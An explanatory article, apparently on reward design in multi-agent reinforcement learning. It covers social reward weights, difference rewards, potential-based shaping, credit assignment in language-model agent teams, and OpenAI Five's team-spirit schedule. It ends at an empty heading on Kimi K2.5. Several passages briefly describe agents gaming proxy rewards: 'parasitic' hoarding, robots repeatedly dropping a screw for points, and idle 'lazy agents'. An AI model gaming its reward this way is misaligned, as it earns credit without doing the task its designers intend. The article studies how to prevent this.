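# Designing shared and social reward terms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

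## What a shared or social reward term is

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, each adjusting its behaviour to increase the numerical rewards it receives. When every agent learns only from its own results, the group can settle into behaviour that is bad for all its members. Designers therefore often make an agent's reward depend on the rest of the group. They may use a team reward, which gives every member the same number, computed from the whole group's results. Or they may keep each agent's separate reward and add a social term, a bonus or deduction that depends on the other agents' rewards or behaviour.

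### Markov games and the general form

The usual model for such a setting is the Markov game. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these actions and the current state of the environment together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives. Two housemates who share a kitchen play roughly this kind of game. The state is how dirty the kitchen is. Every evening each of them cooks, cleans or stays out, and any pans left unwashed are part of the next day's state for both.

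Own reward is what the environment pays one agent for its own results, before a designer adds anything. For a housemate it might be the pleasure of a good meal minus the trouble of any scrubbing. An agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. If r_i(t) is agent i's reward at step t, the return is

G_i = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

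where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 per day, a pleasant evening ten days away counts for about 0.35 of a pleasant evening now. At γ = 0.5 it counts for about a thousandth, and a housemate who discounts that steeply has little reason to clean even for their own sake.

Most designs with a social term fit one formula:

trained reward of agent i = own reward of agent i + w × social term of agent i

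The number w is the mixing weight. The learning algorithm uses only the left-hand side, so the trained reward is a proxy reward, which the agents optimise in place of what the designer wants. The group is judged by its collective return, the sum of all the agents' own rewards over an episode. The trained reward can be high while the collective return is low, because agents can earn a large social term while doing the task badly. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, guard against this in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for teams. A language model writes small programs that give each agent a bonus, and the agents train on the task reward (here a team reward) plus λ times that bonus. Urgun and Gungor then choose between the programs on the task reward alone. They warn that a badly specified bonus can produce "parasitic" strategies, such as hoarding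 resources, which raise an agent's reward without helping with the team's task.

Social terms come in a few families. One gives each agent a share α of the team average. The trained reward is then (1−α)·r_i + α·r̄, where r̄ is the average of all agents' own rewards, including agent i's. This is the general form with weight α and social term r̄ − r_i. A similar family puts weights directly on the agent's own reward and others' rewards. For a pair of agents, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses (1−λ)·r_i + λ·r_j, with α in place of λ, and calls an agent with λ = 0.5 fully prosocial.

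Other terms depend on how rewards are distributed across the group. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) reviews earlier work that penalises an agent for envy when it earns less than others, and for guilt when it earns more. The remaining terms reward behaviour directly, regardless of what any agent earns from it. A designer might reward a cook for handing over an ingredient, or an agent for measurably changing what its partners do.

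### The prisoner's dilemma with a weight on the partner

The kitchen resembles a social dilemma because each housemate gains by leaving the pans, but both do worse if both leave them than if both wash them. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict definition with three conditions. The group's total reward rises whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. The agent that switches receives less reward. Every agent does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

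The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player case. If both agents cooperate, each gets 3, for a total of 6. If both defect, each gets 1, for a total of 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, for a total of 5. An agent that considers only its own reward does better by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own action.

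Now train both agents on (1−λ) times own payoff plus λ times the partner's.

| Agent's action | Trained reward if the partner cooperates | Trained reward if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 − 5λ | 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a defector when 5λ > 1, or λ > 0.2, and to a cooperator when 3 > 5 − 5λ, or λ > 0.4. Above 0.4, each agent does best to cooperate whatever its partner does, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

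When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. In the stable outcomes, one agent defects and collects 5 while the other cooperates and collects 0. A designer who set λ = 0.3 and saw the collective return rise from 2 to 5 might call the term a success, even though the cooperating agent earns less than it did without the term.

Peysakhovich and Lerer caution that in games with richer choices, a weight close to 1 on the partner's reward can teach an agent a policy that is bad for both itself and the group. At λ = 0.7, for instance, an agent that gives up 3 so that its partner gets 2 increases its trained reward by 0.5 (−0.9 + 1.4), though the pair loses 1 overall. This cannot happen when λ is 0.5 or less, because an agent then sacrifices its own reward only where its partner gains more than it loses.

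In the prisoner's dilemma both agents need the term. If only one of them has λ = 0.5, it cooperates and gets 0, while its partner defects and gets 5. One agent with the term can help more in the Stag Hunt, where two agents do best by hunting together, but a lone hunter gets a low payoff and foraging is safe. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium in this game, and the obstacle is risk. Peysakhovich and Lerer set the payoff for joint hunting at 2 and for foraging at 1, varied the payoff for hunting alone, and trained pairs of agents. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. This did not always hold in larger groups. In a Stag Hunt where all five agents were connected to one another, and in a joint project whose success depended on the least effort anyone put in, even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

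### Why weights from different papers do not compare

If an agent's reward puts weight α on the two-player team average, the weight on the partner's payoff is λ = α/2. The threshold of λ = 0.4 is therefore equivalent to α = 0.8 in the same game. An engineer who read λ = 0.5 in one paper and set α = 0.5 in a team-average design would get λ = 0.25, which is in the range where one agent exploits the other.

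Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, collected four published formulas for weighing group against own payoff and proved how to convert between them. In a game with n players, a weight of w in the first formula in the table below corresponds to weights of nw/(1+nw), w/(1+w) and w/(1+2w) in the next three, respectively. The last row is the convention of Willis and colleagues, in which s is the share of its own reward that each agent keeps when all agents agree to split the rest among the others. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends that convention to Markov games.

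| Trained reward | Value from which cooperating is the better reply to either action, in the game above |
|---|---|
| own + w × sum of all payoffs | 2 |
| (1−w) × own + w × team average | 0.8 |
| (1−w) × own + w × sum of all payoffs | 0.67 |
| (1−w) × own + w × partner's | 0.4 |
| s × own + (1−s) × partner's | 0.6, with lower values more cooperative |

The payoffs used for the prisoner's dilemma vary. Willis and colleagues give a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which makes their threshold for s 0.75.

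The prosocial agent in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) puts a weight of 1 on its own reward and 1 on the other agent's. This expresses the same preference as Peysakhovich and Lerer's weight of 0.5 but doubles the combined reward. The best responses stay the same, but the learning algorithm has to handle larger rewards. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target "reward angle" instead of a weight on the partner's reward. The angle represents the balance the agent should aim for between its own reward and the others'.

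The meaning of α also depends on group size. With five agents and α = 0.8, an agent's own result has weight 0.36 and each of the other four has weight 0.16. With two agents, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

### Conflicting incentives and slow learning

A group term may be meant to solve either of two problems that are easily confused. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) lists them separately: individual and collective incentives diverge, and, when a team reaches its goal, it is unclear which agent's action deserved the reward.

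The only problem in the prisoner's dilemma is the conflict of incentives. An agent can learn exactly what reward each action brings, but more experience just makes it defect more reliably, so only changing its reward will help.

The other problem is credit assignment, working out which agent's actions caused a shared result. It arises even when all agents receive the same team reward and so have the same interests. An agent may act correctly just as a teammate blunders, and then receive a low reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such signals spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Agents that learn independently struggle to tell a teammate's exploration from chance events in the environment. This gets harder as the group grows, because most changes in the team reward then have nothing to do with any given agent.

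The same paper describes the "lazy agent", which receives the team reward while contributing little to it. Its example is a two-player football team rewarded for goals scored. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots have worse outcomes on average, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. Sunehag and colleagues also found this pattern in their own experiments when they trained a single controller for two agents. One agent became useful and the other stayed idle, because the second agent's exploration would have hindered the first and lowered the team reward.

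Unlike a defector, a lazy agent gains nothing by holding back. The weaker footballer receives the same reward as its teammate and would earn more if it learned to shoot. Raising the mixing weight cannot help here because both players already receive only the team reward.

Fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. Giving the team average more weight in each agent's training reward reduces the conflict of incentives, but it also makes the agent's own effect harder to detect. With n agents trained on the full average, each agent's own reward has a weight of only 1/n. Giving the average less weight makes the signal clearer but may bring the conflict back.

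Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward unchanged and trained a network to split the team's expected return into a sum of parts, one for each agent, each computed from that agent's own observations. Difference rewards change the reward itself, giving each agent the group's result minus what that result would have been without the agent's action.

### Shaping that leaves the game unchanged

Some designers want faster learning and no change to the game. For them there is potential-based reward shaping. The designer attaches a score Φ to every state, called its potential, and pays an agent the discounted change in that score whenever the state moves from s to s′:

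F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a messy kitchen has a potential of 4 and a tidy one 7, with γ = 0.9, then tidying up gives a reward of 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, and letting the kitchen get messy again gives 0.9 × 4 − 7 = −3.4. A housemate who tidies on the first evening and makes a mess on the second gets 2.3 − 0.9 × 3.4 = −0.76. One who leaves the mess alone on both evenings gets −0.4 each time, which with discounting also totals −0.76. The potentials in between cancel, so the total depends only on where the episode starts and ends. With a flat bonus for each tidying, a housemate could make a mess in order to collect the bonus again. Su and colleagues imagine warehouse robots similarly picking up and dropping one screw repeatedly for points.

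If the final state has potential zero, or if the game runs forever, the shaping payments add up to −Φ of the starting state. Agents' behaviour can't change this sum, so the return of every policy an agent could choose shifts by the same amount, and its best replies to the other agents stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the single-agent proofs to groups of learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) states the result as a theorem that potential-based shaping is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the Nash equilibria stay the same. *ARMS* (2026), which automatically constructs shaping rewards for tasks with rare rewards, builds on this invariance.

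Potential-based shaping therefore cannot remove a social dilemma. If 10 is added to every payoff an agent can earn in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent still defects, because defecting earns 15 rather than 13 when its partner cooperates and 11 rather than 10 when its partner defects. A weight on the partner's payoff can remove the dilemma because that payoff depends on the agents' actions as well as on the state. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows that when each agent receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. He calls the result "a different game with a different answer". He grants that this may be the right engineering decision, but asks designers to report it as a change to the problem rather than a faster way of solving it.

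Where a game has several equilibria, shaping can still affect which one the agents reach. This explains an early result that looks like a counterexample. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) applied shaping to the repeated game and found, in preliminary experiments, that shaped agents could lead adaptive opponents into stable cooperation. Agents that remember earlier rounds can retaliate, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the repeated game, though not of the one-shot game, and shaping can steer the agents towards it.

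*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping may improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the designer's heuristic. The guarantee also requires shaping and learning to use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* used 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for most of the learning, and reports that the mismatch had a negligible practical effect, though it tested this in only one scenario.

### What counts as the group's good

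The collective return is a sum, and a sum is only one way to measure how well a group is doing. Another is the reward of the worst-off member, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. A third family lowers the total when rewards are unequal, for instance by subtracting the gap between the two agents. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, they give:

| Own rewards | Sum | Minimum | Sum minus gap |
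|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first on all three measures, but second place depends on the measure. The lopsided outcome that λ = 0.3 produces is much better than mutual defection by the sum, but worse by the other two.

If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, they also disagree about which outcome is best. The lopsided outcome now totals 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so two agents trained on the sum do best when one exploits the other. Li and colleagues show a milder version of this problem in a two-player game whose rewards are smooth functions of the players' actions. Learning on the summed reward reached the maximum collective reward, but player 1's own reward rose and fell along the way.

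The measure also determines which games count as social dilemmas. Under Willis and colleagues' definition, the prisoner's dilemma is no longer one if the measure is the minimum reward instead of the sum, because an agent that cooperates with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Another measure, from bargaining theory, multiplies together how much more each agent gets than it would if cooperation failed. Garrido-Merchán describes choosing among such measures as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so training longer or with a better algorithm will not settle it.

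A measure of inequality is not enough on its own, because it can be the same whether payoffs are high or low. Urgun and Gungor compute a payoff imbalance between agents' bonuses, which for two agents is the difference between their totals divided by the sum of the totals' absolute values. For the payoffs above, the imbalance is 0 both when each agent gets 3 and when each gets 1. Urgun and Gungor feed the imbalance back to the language model that writes the bonus programs, but do not use it in the final selection.

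## Choosing a bar night: the group's reward or each agent's difference to it

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, tested a difference reward on a puzzle about a crowded bar. Challet and Marsili, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, give the original puzzle: 100 customers decide independently whether to visit a bar with 60 seats, and nobody enjoys it when it is crowded. Wolpert and Tumer changed the question from whether to go to which night. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights, and a night with x guests is worth

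α·x·exp(−x/6)

to the group. The weight α says how much that night matters. A night's value rises until six guests have come and falls from there on, and the group's result for the week is the sum over the seven nights. Six guests on every night would take only 42 agents, so most of the 168 have to go somewhere they are not wanted.

### Three rewards for the same week

Wolpert and Tumer compared three ways of paying the agents:

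- G, the global reward, gives every agent the group's total for the week. It is a team reward.
- UD, uniform division, splits each night's value equally among that night's guests.
- WL, the "wonderful life" reward, is the difference reward: the group's total minus the total with that agent struck from the attendance list. The name comes from the Frank Capra film.

UD and WL can give the same guest very different rewards. If the 6 in the formula is replaced with 5 and α is 1, five guests are ideal. Five guests produce a value of 5·exp(−1) = 1.839 and six produce 6·exp(−1.2) = 1.807, so the sixth guest lowers the night's value by 0.032. WL gives that guest −0.032, while UD gives it a sixth of 1.807, or 0.301. The UD reward comes out of the other five guests' shares, which fall from 0.368 to 0.301 each, a combined loss of 0.333. With the paper's own 6 in the formula, the seventh guest gets 0.311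 under UD while lowering the night's value by 0.027.

G also falls by 0.032 when the sixth guest arrives, so it correctly penalizes that choice. But if three extra agents turn up the same week on another night that had five guests, that night's contribution to G falls by 0.224. The sixth guest's reward then falls by a further 0.224, seven times the effect of its own choice.

### What the agents learned

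The learning rule was deliberately simple. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After a visit, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had just received. It then chose its next night at random, increasingly favouring nights with higher estimates as time went on. Wolpert and Tumer used the same settings for all three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs. They tried two sets of weights, one in which all nights count equally and one in which a single night has weight 7 and the rest have weight 0. The weekly totals in the last column come from a companion paper on the same experiment, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999).

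| Reward | Weeks to reach the optimum, one night counts | Weeks to reach the optimum, all nights count | Average weekly total around week 2000, all nights count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WL | about 250 | fewer than 220 | 13.05 |
| G | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| UD | never, and results got worse with learning | never, and results got worse with learning | 3.25 |

UD fails because each agent does best on the emptiest night. Each guest on a night with x guests receives exp(−x/6), which shrinks with every arrival. The agents therefore spread evenly, 24 to a night. A night with 24 guests is worth 0.44, so all seven nights together are worth about 3.1.

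Under WL, six nights had six guests each, and the remaining 132 agents all attended the seventh. WL leads to this arrangement because an extra guest does less damage on a night that is already overcrowded. The penalty is 0.058 for being one of 24 guests and 0.029 for being one of 30. The total reward of 13.05 is close to the best possible, 13.24. But 132 of the 168 agents attend a night so crowded that it is worth almost nothing, so a designer who cared about the worst-off agent would not want this arrangement.

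Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in the version where one night counts, and compared results in week 2000. UD did badly at every size. G did well in small groups but got worse as the group grew, while WL's results hardly changed.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer explain these results with two properties. They call a reward "factored", or aligned, if any change in one agent's behaviour that raises its reward also raises the group's result, provided everyone else stays as they are. G is aligned by definition. UD is not, although the UD rewards add up to the group's total and any change that benefited every agent would therefore benefit the group. Each agent chooses alone, and the sixth guest gains by arriving even when that lowers the group's total.

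The other property, learnability, compares how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action with how strongly it responds to everyone else's. G has low learnability because 167 other agents also affect it. UD is much easier to learn from because it depends only on attendance on the agent's own night, not the other six, so its agents learn quickly and reliably, although they learn the wrong behavior.

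WL has most of both. The term it subtracts, the total without the agent, is the same whichever night the agent picks. Subtracting it therefore cannot change which night comes out best, and WL ranks the agent's options just as G does. But the subtraction cancels the six nights the agent did not attend, and nearly all the noise with them. For evenly spread agents, Wolpert and Tumer put WL's learnability at about 11 times that of G. (Their printed formula gives about 23 for 168 agents, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.)

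In general, no reward can be both perfectly aligned with the group's result and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own action. Suppose the group's result is a × b, where one agent chooses a and another chooses b. Raising a helps if b is positive and hurts if b is negative, so any reward based on a alone will sometimes favour the action that is worse for the group. Wolpert and Tumer advise designers to increasingly favour alignment as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that the group does not settle in a bad one.

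### When the counterfactual is wrong

Computing WL requires working out what the total would have been without the agent. In the bar problem, an agent that knows the formula can do this from the head count for its own night, whereas someone must collect all seven nights' counts to compute G. The WL calculation ignores that an agent's choice this week slightly changes what the others earn and so where they go later, but this made no visible difference in the bar.

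Wolpert and Tumer then built a case where ignoring an agent's influence on others can make its reward favor the wrong choice. They gave each "leader" two "followers", who always attend the leader's night whatever they would have picked. In an example with two nights, 0 and 1, the group gets 1 when a trio attends night 1 and 0 when it attends night 0. A correct counterfactual moves all three agents to night 0, so the leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1. If the designer forgets the followers, the counterfactual moves only the leader and leaves the followers on night 1. That combination cannot occur, but the formula for the group's result still assigns it a value. If that value is 3, the leader gets 1 − 3 = −2 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

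When the rewards were chosen to make this mistake as harmful as possible, performance started poor and got worse. The fix was to use past attendance to estimate which two agents' choices correlated most with each agent's own, and include those two in that agent's counterfactual. When this fix was introduced after 500 weeks, the groups reached the optimum almost immediately.

### SHARP: the same subtraction for language models

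*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to language-model teams. Its method, SHARP, trains a planner that breaks a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with web search and Python. A single model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, plays every role under different prompts. Each agent's trained reward is

0.9 × accuracy + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

Accuracy is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and every agent receives the same number. The tool score rates whether the agent's tool calls were valid. A worker's marginal credit is the accuracy of the run minus the accuracy of the same run with that worker's contribution masked, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is a multiple of the average credit of its workers, with negative values counted as zero.

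If all tool calls are valid and score 1, a worker gets 1.9 when the answer is correct but would have been wrong without it. It gets 1.0 when the answer is correct and would have been correct anyway, and −0.8 when the answer is wrong but would have been correct without it. SHARP then compares each agent's reward with that agent's average over several runs on the same question.

SHARP was trained on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, and tested on 200 others. It was also tested on GAIA-text, WebWalkerQA and FRAMES without training on them. The paper reports gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, but these are relative gains over the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. The comparison with MATPO, a planner-and-worker method trained on a shared reward without individual credit, is more informative.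 SHARP averages 32.56 against MATPO's 30.81, a lead of 1.75 points. It leads by 3.76 points on MuSiQue, which is seven or eight questions out of 200, and by 0.19 on FRAMES.

A test that removed parts of the reward gives some support to the credit term. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 without marginal credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. The masked runs increased the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

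### What removing an agent can measure

The "Shapley" in SHARP's full name refers to a different and more demanding calculation. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, considers every order in which the agents could have joined the team and averages what an agent adds when it joins. SHARP's formula removes one worker from the full team and stops there, which makes it a difference reward. (The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SHARP as sampling coalitions of agents, but the formula does not do this.)

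The two calculations give different credits when agents duplicate each other's work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes an example in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them doesn't lose the answer, so each gets zero credit. The Shapley value gives each 14/3, because whichever agent joins first adds the full 14 and each is first in a third of the orders. If two workers instead each find one of two indispensable facts, removing either loses the answer, so both get full credit and the credits add up to twice the result.

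A difference reward of zero correctly measures the effect of one duplicate agent leaving while the other two stay. But it is a poor learning signal when all three agents learn at the same time, because they could all drop the work together. This problem may be common in practice. After SHARP training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative. Masking any one of the other 83% or so changed nothing, but masking calls one at a time cannot distinguish useless calls from duplicated ones.

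Shapley values are practical to compute in some tasks. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses them where a group's output is the combined list of its members' claims, so any subset of members can be scored from claims already recorded, without running the team again. In most teams, each subset would need its own run, and the number of subsets doubles with every added agent. For this reason, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time. It also requires that the counterfactual not depend on what the removed agent did, which is the condition that keeps WL aligned.

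An agent's credit also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. One team reward in *COSAC* (2026) is the fraction of agents that give the most common answer, or zero if that answer is wrong. If all three agents are right, deleting one leaves two that still agree, so the reward stays at 1 and the deleted agent's credit is zero. If the agent is instead counted as giving no answer, the reward falls to two thirds and its credit is one third.

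Language-model teams have a further difficulty because agents read each other's messages. In one run printed in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, a worker looked up a population share and the team correctly answered 92%. With the worker masked, the planner noticed that the tool's response was missing, relied on memory and answered 85%. The worker's credit therefore depends partly on how well the planner guesses in a situation it never meets in normal use. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives this as one reason a removal-based reward did slightly worse on clinical measures than a plain shared reward.

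Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that running more trials does not shrink this error. They argue that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, whereas training needs the value of a particular message. The error shifts the estimated value of every possible message at a given point by the same amount, so it preserves their order but distorts comparisons between agents. Their method, C3, keeps the agent and changes its message. It returns to the point where the agent wrote, samples alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the run with each one. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from 16, compared with 0.29 for a network trained to predict the values. In training a two-agent team, C3 beat the stronger of two baselines by 8.28 points on a mathematics test. To restart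 a run, C3 needs a complete record of everything that affects the later agents, which is not available when, for example, a team acts on a website that changes in the meantime.

Even an exact counterfactual can assign the wrong credit if the scores it compares are flawed. SHARP calls a worker harmful if the team's answer was scored as wrong with that worker and would have been scored as right without it. One of its published examples is a worker that was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and correctly replied that no formal parties existed yet.

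## Dota 2 and Kimi K2.5: reward weights that change during training

Difference rewards require working out what would have happened without an agent. A method called annealing takes less computation. It keeps the group term simple and gradually changes its weight during training. OpenAI (2018) used it for OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2.5, a language model released in early 2026 that can delegate parts of a task to other agents.

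Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was built to play the game and how it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each of OpenAI Five's heroes takes about 20,000 actions.

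A separate copy of the same neural network controls each of the five heroes. In the June 2018 version, the heroes could not send each other messages, and a single number in the reward controlled their teamwork.

### What OpenAI Five was paid for

A win comes only once, after thousands of actions, and reveals little about which of them helped. Berner and colleagues therefore added rewards for results that human players generally consider good. They drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These were the main items:

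| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy's main building from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero that gains it |
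| Recovering from zero to full health | 2, and the reverse for losing it | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |

The weight for killing an enemy hero is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which would otherwise make the total reward for a kill too high.

Berner and colleagues modelled their list of rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold, so the rewards do not cancel out.

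All five heroes on a team win or lose together, so the game itself gives teammates no reason to compete. But the reward list does if it rewards each hero only for its own gold and experience. When two teammates chase the same enemy, each then gets more reward by landing the final blow.

### How team spirit shares a reward

OpenAI Five used the team-average formula, with a mixing weight τ that OpenAI called "team spirit". If hero i has earned ρ_i from the list and the five heroes have earned ρ̄ on average, the hero's reward becomes

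r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·ρ̄

Suppose a kill brings 200 gold and 200 experience. The killer receives 1.2 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, and loses 0.6 for the kill. Its net reward is 1, and its teammates receive nothing.

| Team spirit | Killer's reward | Each teammate's reward | What teammates must gain in total for a hero to give up 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
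| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The five rewards add up to 1 in every row, so team spirit only changes how the heroes divide the reward. At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero that leaves the kill to a teammate gets 0.06 instead of 0.76. At 1.0, it gets 0.20 either way, so the better choice depends on which hero can make better use of the gold.

The last column comes from the same formula. A hero that gives up c in reward so that its teammates gain b in total changes its own reward by −c·(1 − 0.8τ) + b·0.2τ. Dying carries a reward of −1, so at a team spirit of 0.3, accepting certain death raises a hero's own reward only if its teammates gain more than 12.7 in total. At a team spirit of 1.0, any sacrifice that increases the team's total reward also raises the hero's own.

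Team spirit does not affect rewards that every hero receives in full. Destroying the tower with the smallest reward gives each hero 2.25 at any value of τ, while the reward a hero gets for its own gold falls as τ rises. Counting only the reward for gaining gold, destroying that tower is worth as much to a hero as collecting about 490 gold at τ = 0.3 and 1,875 gold at τ = 1. Raising team spirit therefore makes heroes less competitive with each other and also makes buildings more valuable to each of them compared with gold.

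### Subtracting the opponents' reward

Berner and colleagues then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI Five trained by playing against itself and its past versions. Without the subtraction, both teams could have earned a high reward by collecting gold without fighting. If every hero on both sides collects 100 gold, each hero's reward is 0.6 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

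The subtraction also gives heroes a reason to defend, because losing a tower worth 2.25 to the attackers now lowers each defender's reward by 2.25. The subtraction works the same way at every value of team spirit, since sharing rewards within a team doesn't change the team's average.

Berner and colleagues also reduced rewards as a game went on, multiplying every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a kill counted for about a fifth of what it did at the start. Without this adjustment, learning would concentrate on the late game, when heroes are stronger and earn much more reward.

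### From mostly own reward to mostly team reward

The published values of team spirit come from three training runs:

| Run | Team spirit at the start | Team spirit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The run behind the June 2018 announcement | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rerun, started in May 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The 2018 announcement gives only the range "from 0 to 1" for team spirit, which may be rounded. It appeared five days before the start of the run that later beat OG. Berner and colleagues then trained Rerun from scratch, using the final versions of the game and the code. Starting on day 13, they raised its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to continue to 1.0 but stopped training after Rerun overtook OpenAI Five.

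Berner and colleagues started with a low team spirit because it gave individual heroes a clearer signal while they learned to fight. If the five heroes' individual earnings vary independently and by equal amounts, and the opponents are ignored, a hero's own earnings account for about 98% of the variance in its reward at a team spirit of 0.3, about 56% at 0.8, and 20% at 1.0.

The aim was still to win as a team, so Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes eventually to choose actions that benefited the whole team. Their schedule gives the heroes a clear reward signal while they learn basic skills, then shifts towards shared incentives.

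### What the tests of team spirit covered

Berner and colleagues compared different values of team spirit, but only early in training. They rated skill with TrueSkill, on which random play scores 0, a simple hand-written bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest learning below a rating of 125, but 0.5 was best at 150 and 175.

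Berner and colleagues hypothesized that a team spirit of 1.0 would be best later in training. Rerun had already reached a rating of 210 when its team spirit began to rise towards 0.8, so the comparison ended well before the project used high values. They report no comparison of the full schedule with a fixed weight, and never isolated the effect of team spirit on the finished agent.

They did run such a late test for another annealed setting, the planning horizon, or how far ahead an agent takes rewards into account. They continued training a skilled agent, originally trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, at several longer horizons, with 180 seconds as the control. Agents with longer horizons won more games, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. The same experiment with team spirit held at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 would have shown whether the later part of the schedule helped.

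Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five without ever going above 0.8, so a value of 1.0 was not necessary to reach that level. But this does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also had the final game rules and network design from the start, whereas OpenAI Five went through more than twenty major changes.

Another experiment removed every reward except those for winning and losing. All five heroes then received the same reward, so team spirit had no effect. The team still reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written bot's, although it needed far more experience than with the full list of rewards. Berner and colleagues saw it play less effectively at the start of games but coordinate fights near the end. A pure team reward could therefore produce teamwork in Dota 2, at least with a planning horizon of an hour instead of 180 seconds.

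Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the 2018 version, also noticed the teamwork, telling OpenAI, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy." The later agent also learned to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes. A high team spirit should encourage this, since a weaker hero then loses little by leaving gold to a stronger teammate. Without a comparison, though, the same behaviour could have come from the large rewards for towers and for winning, which every hero receives at any team spirit.

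### Kimi K2.5 and the problem of delegation

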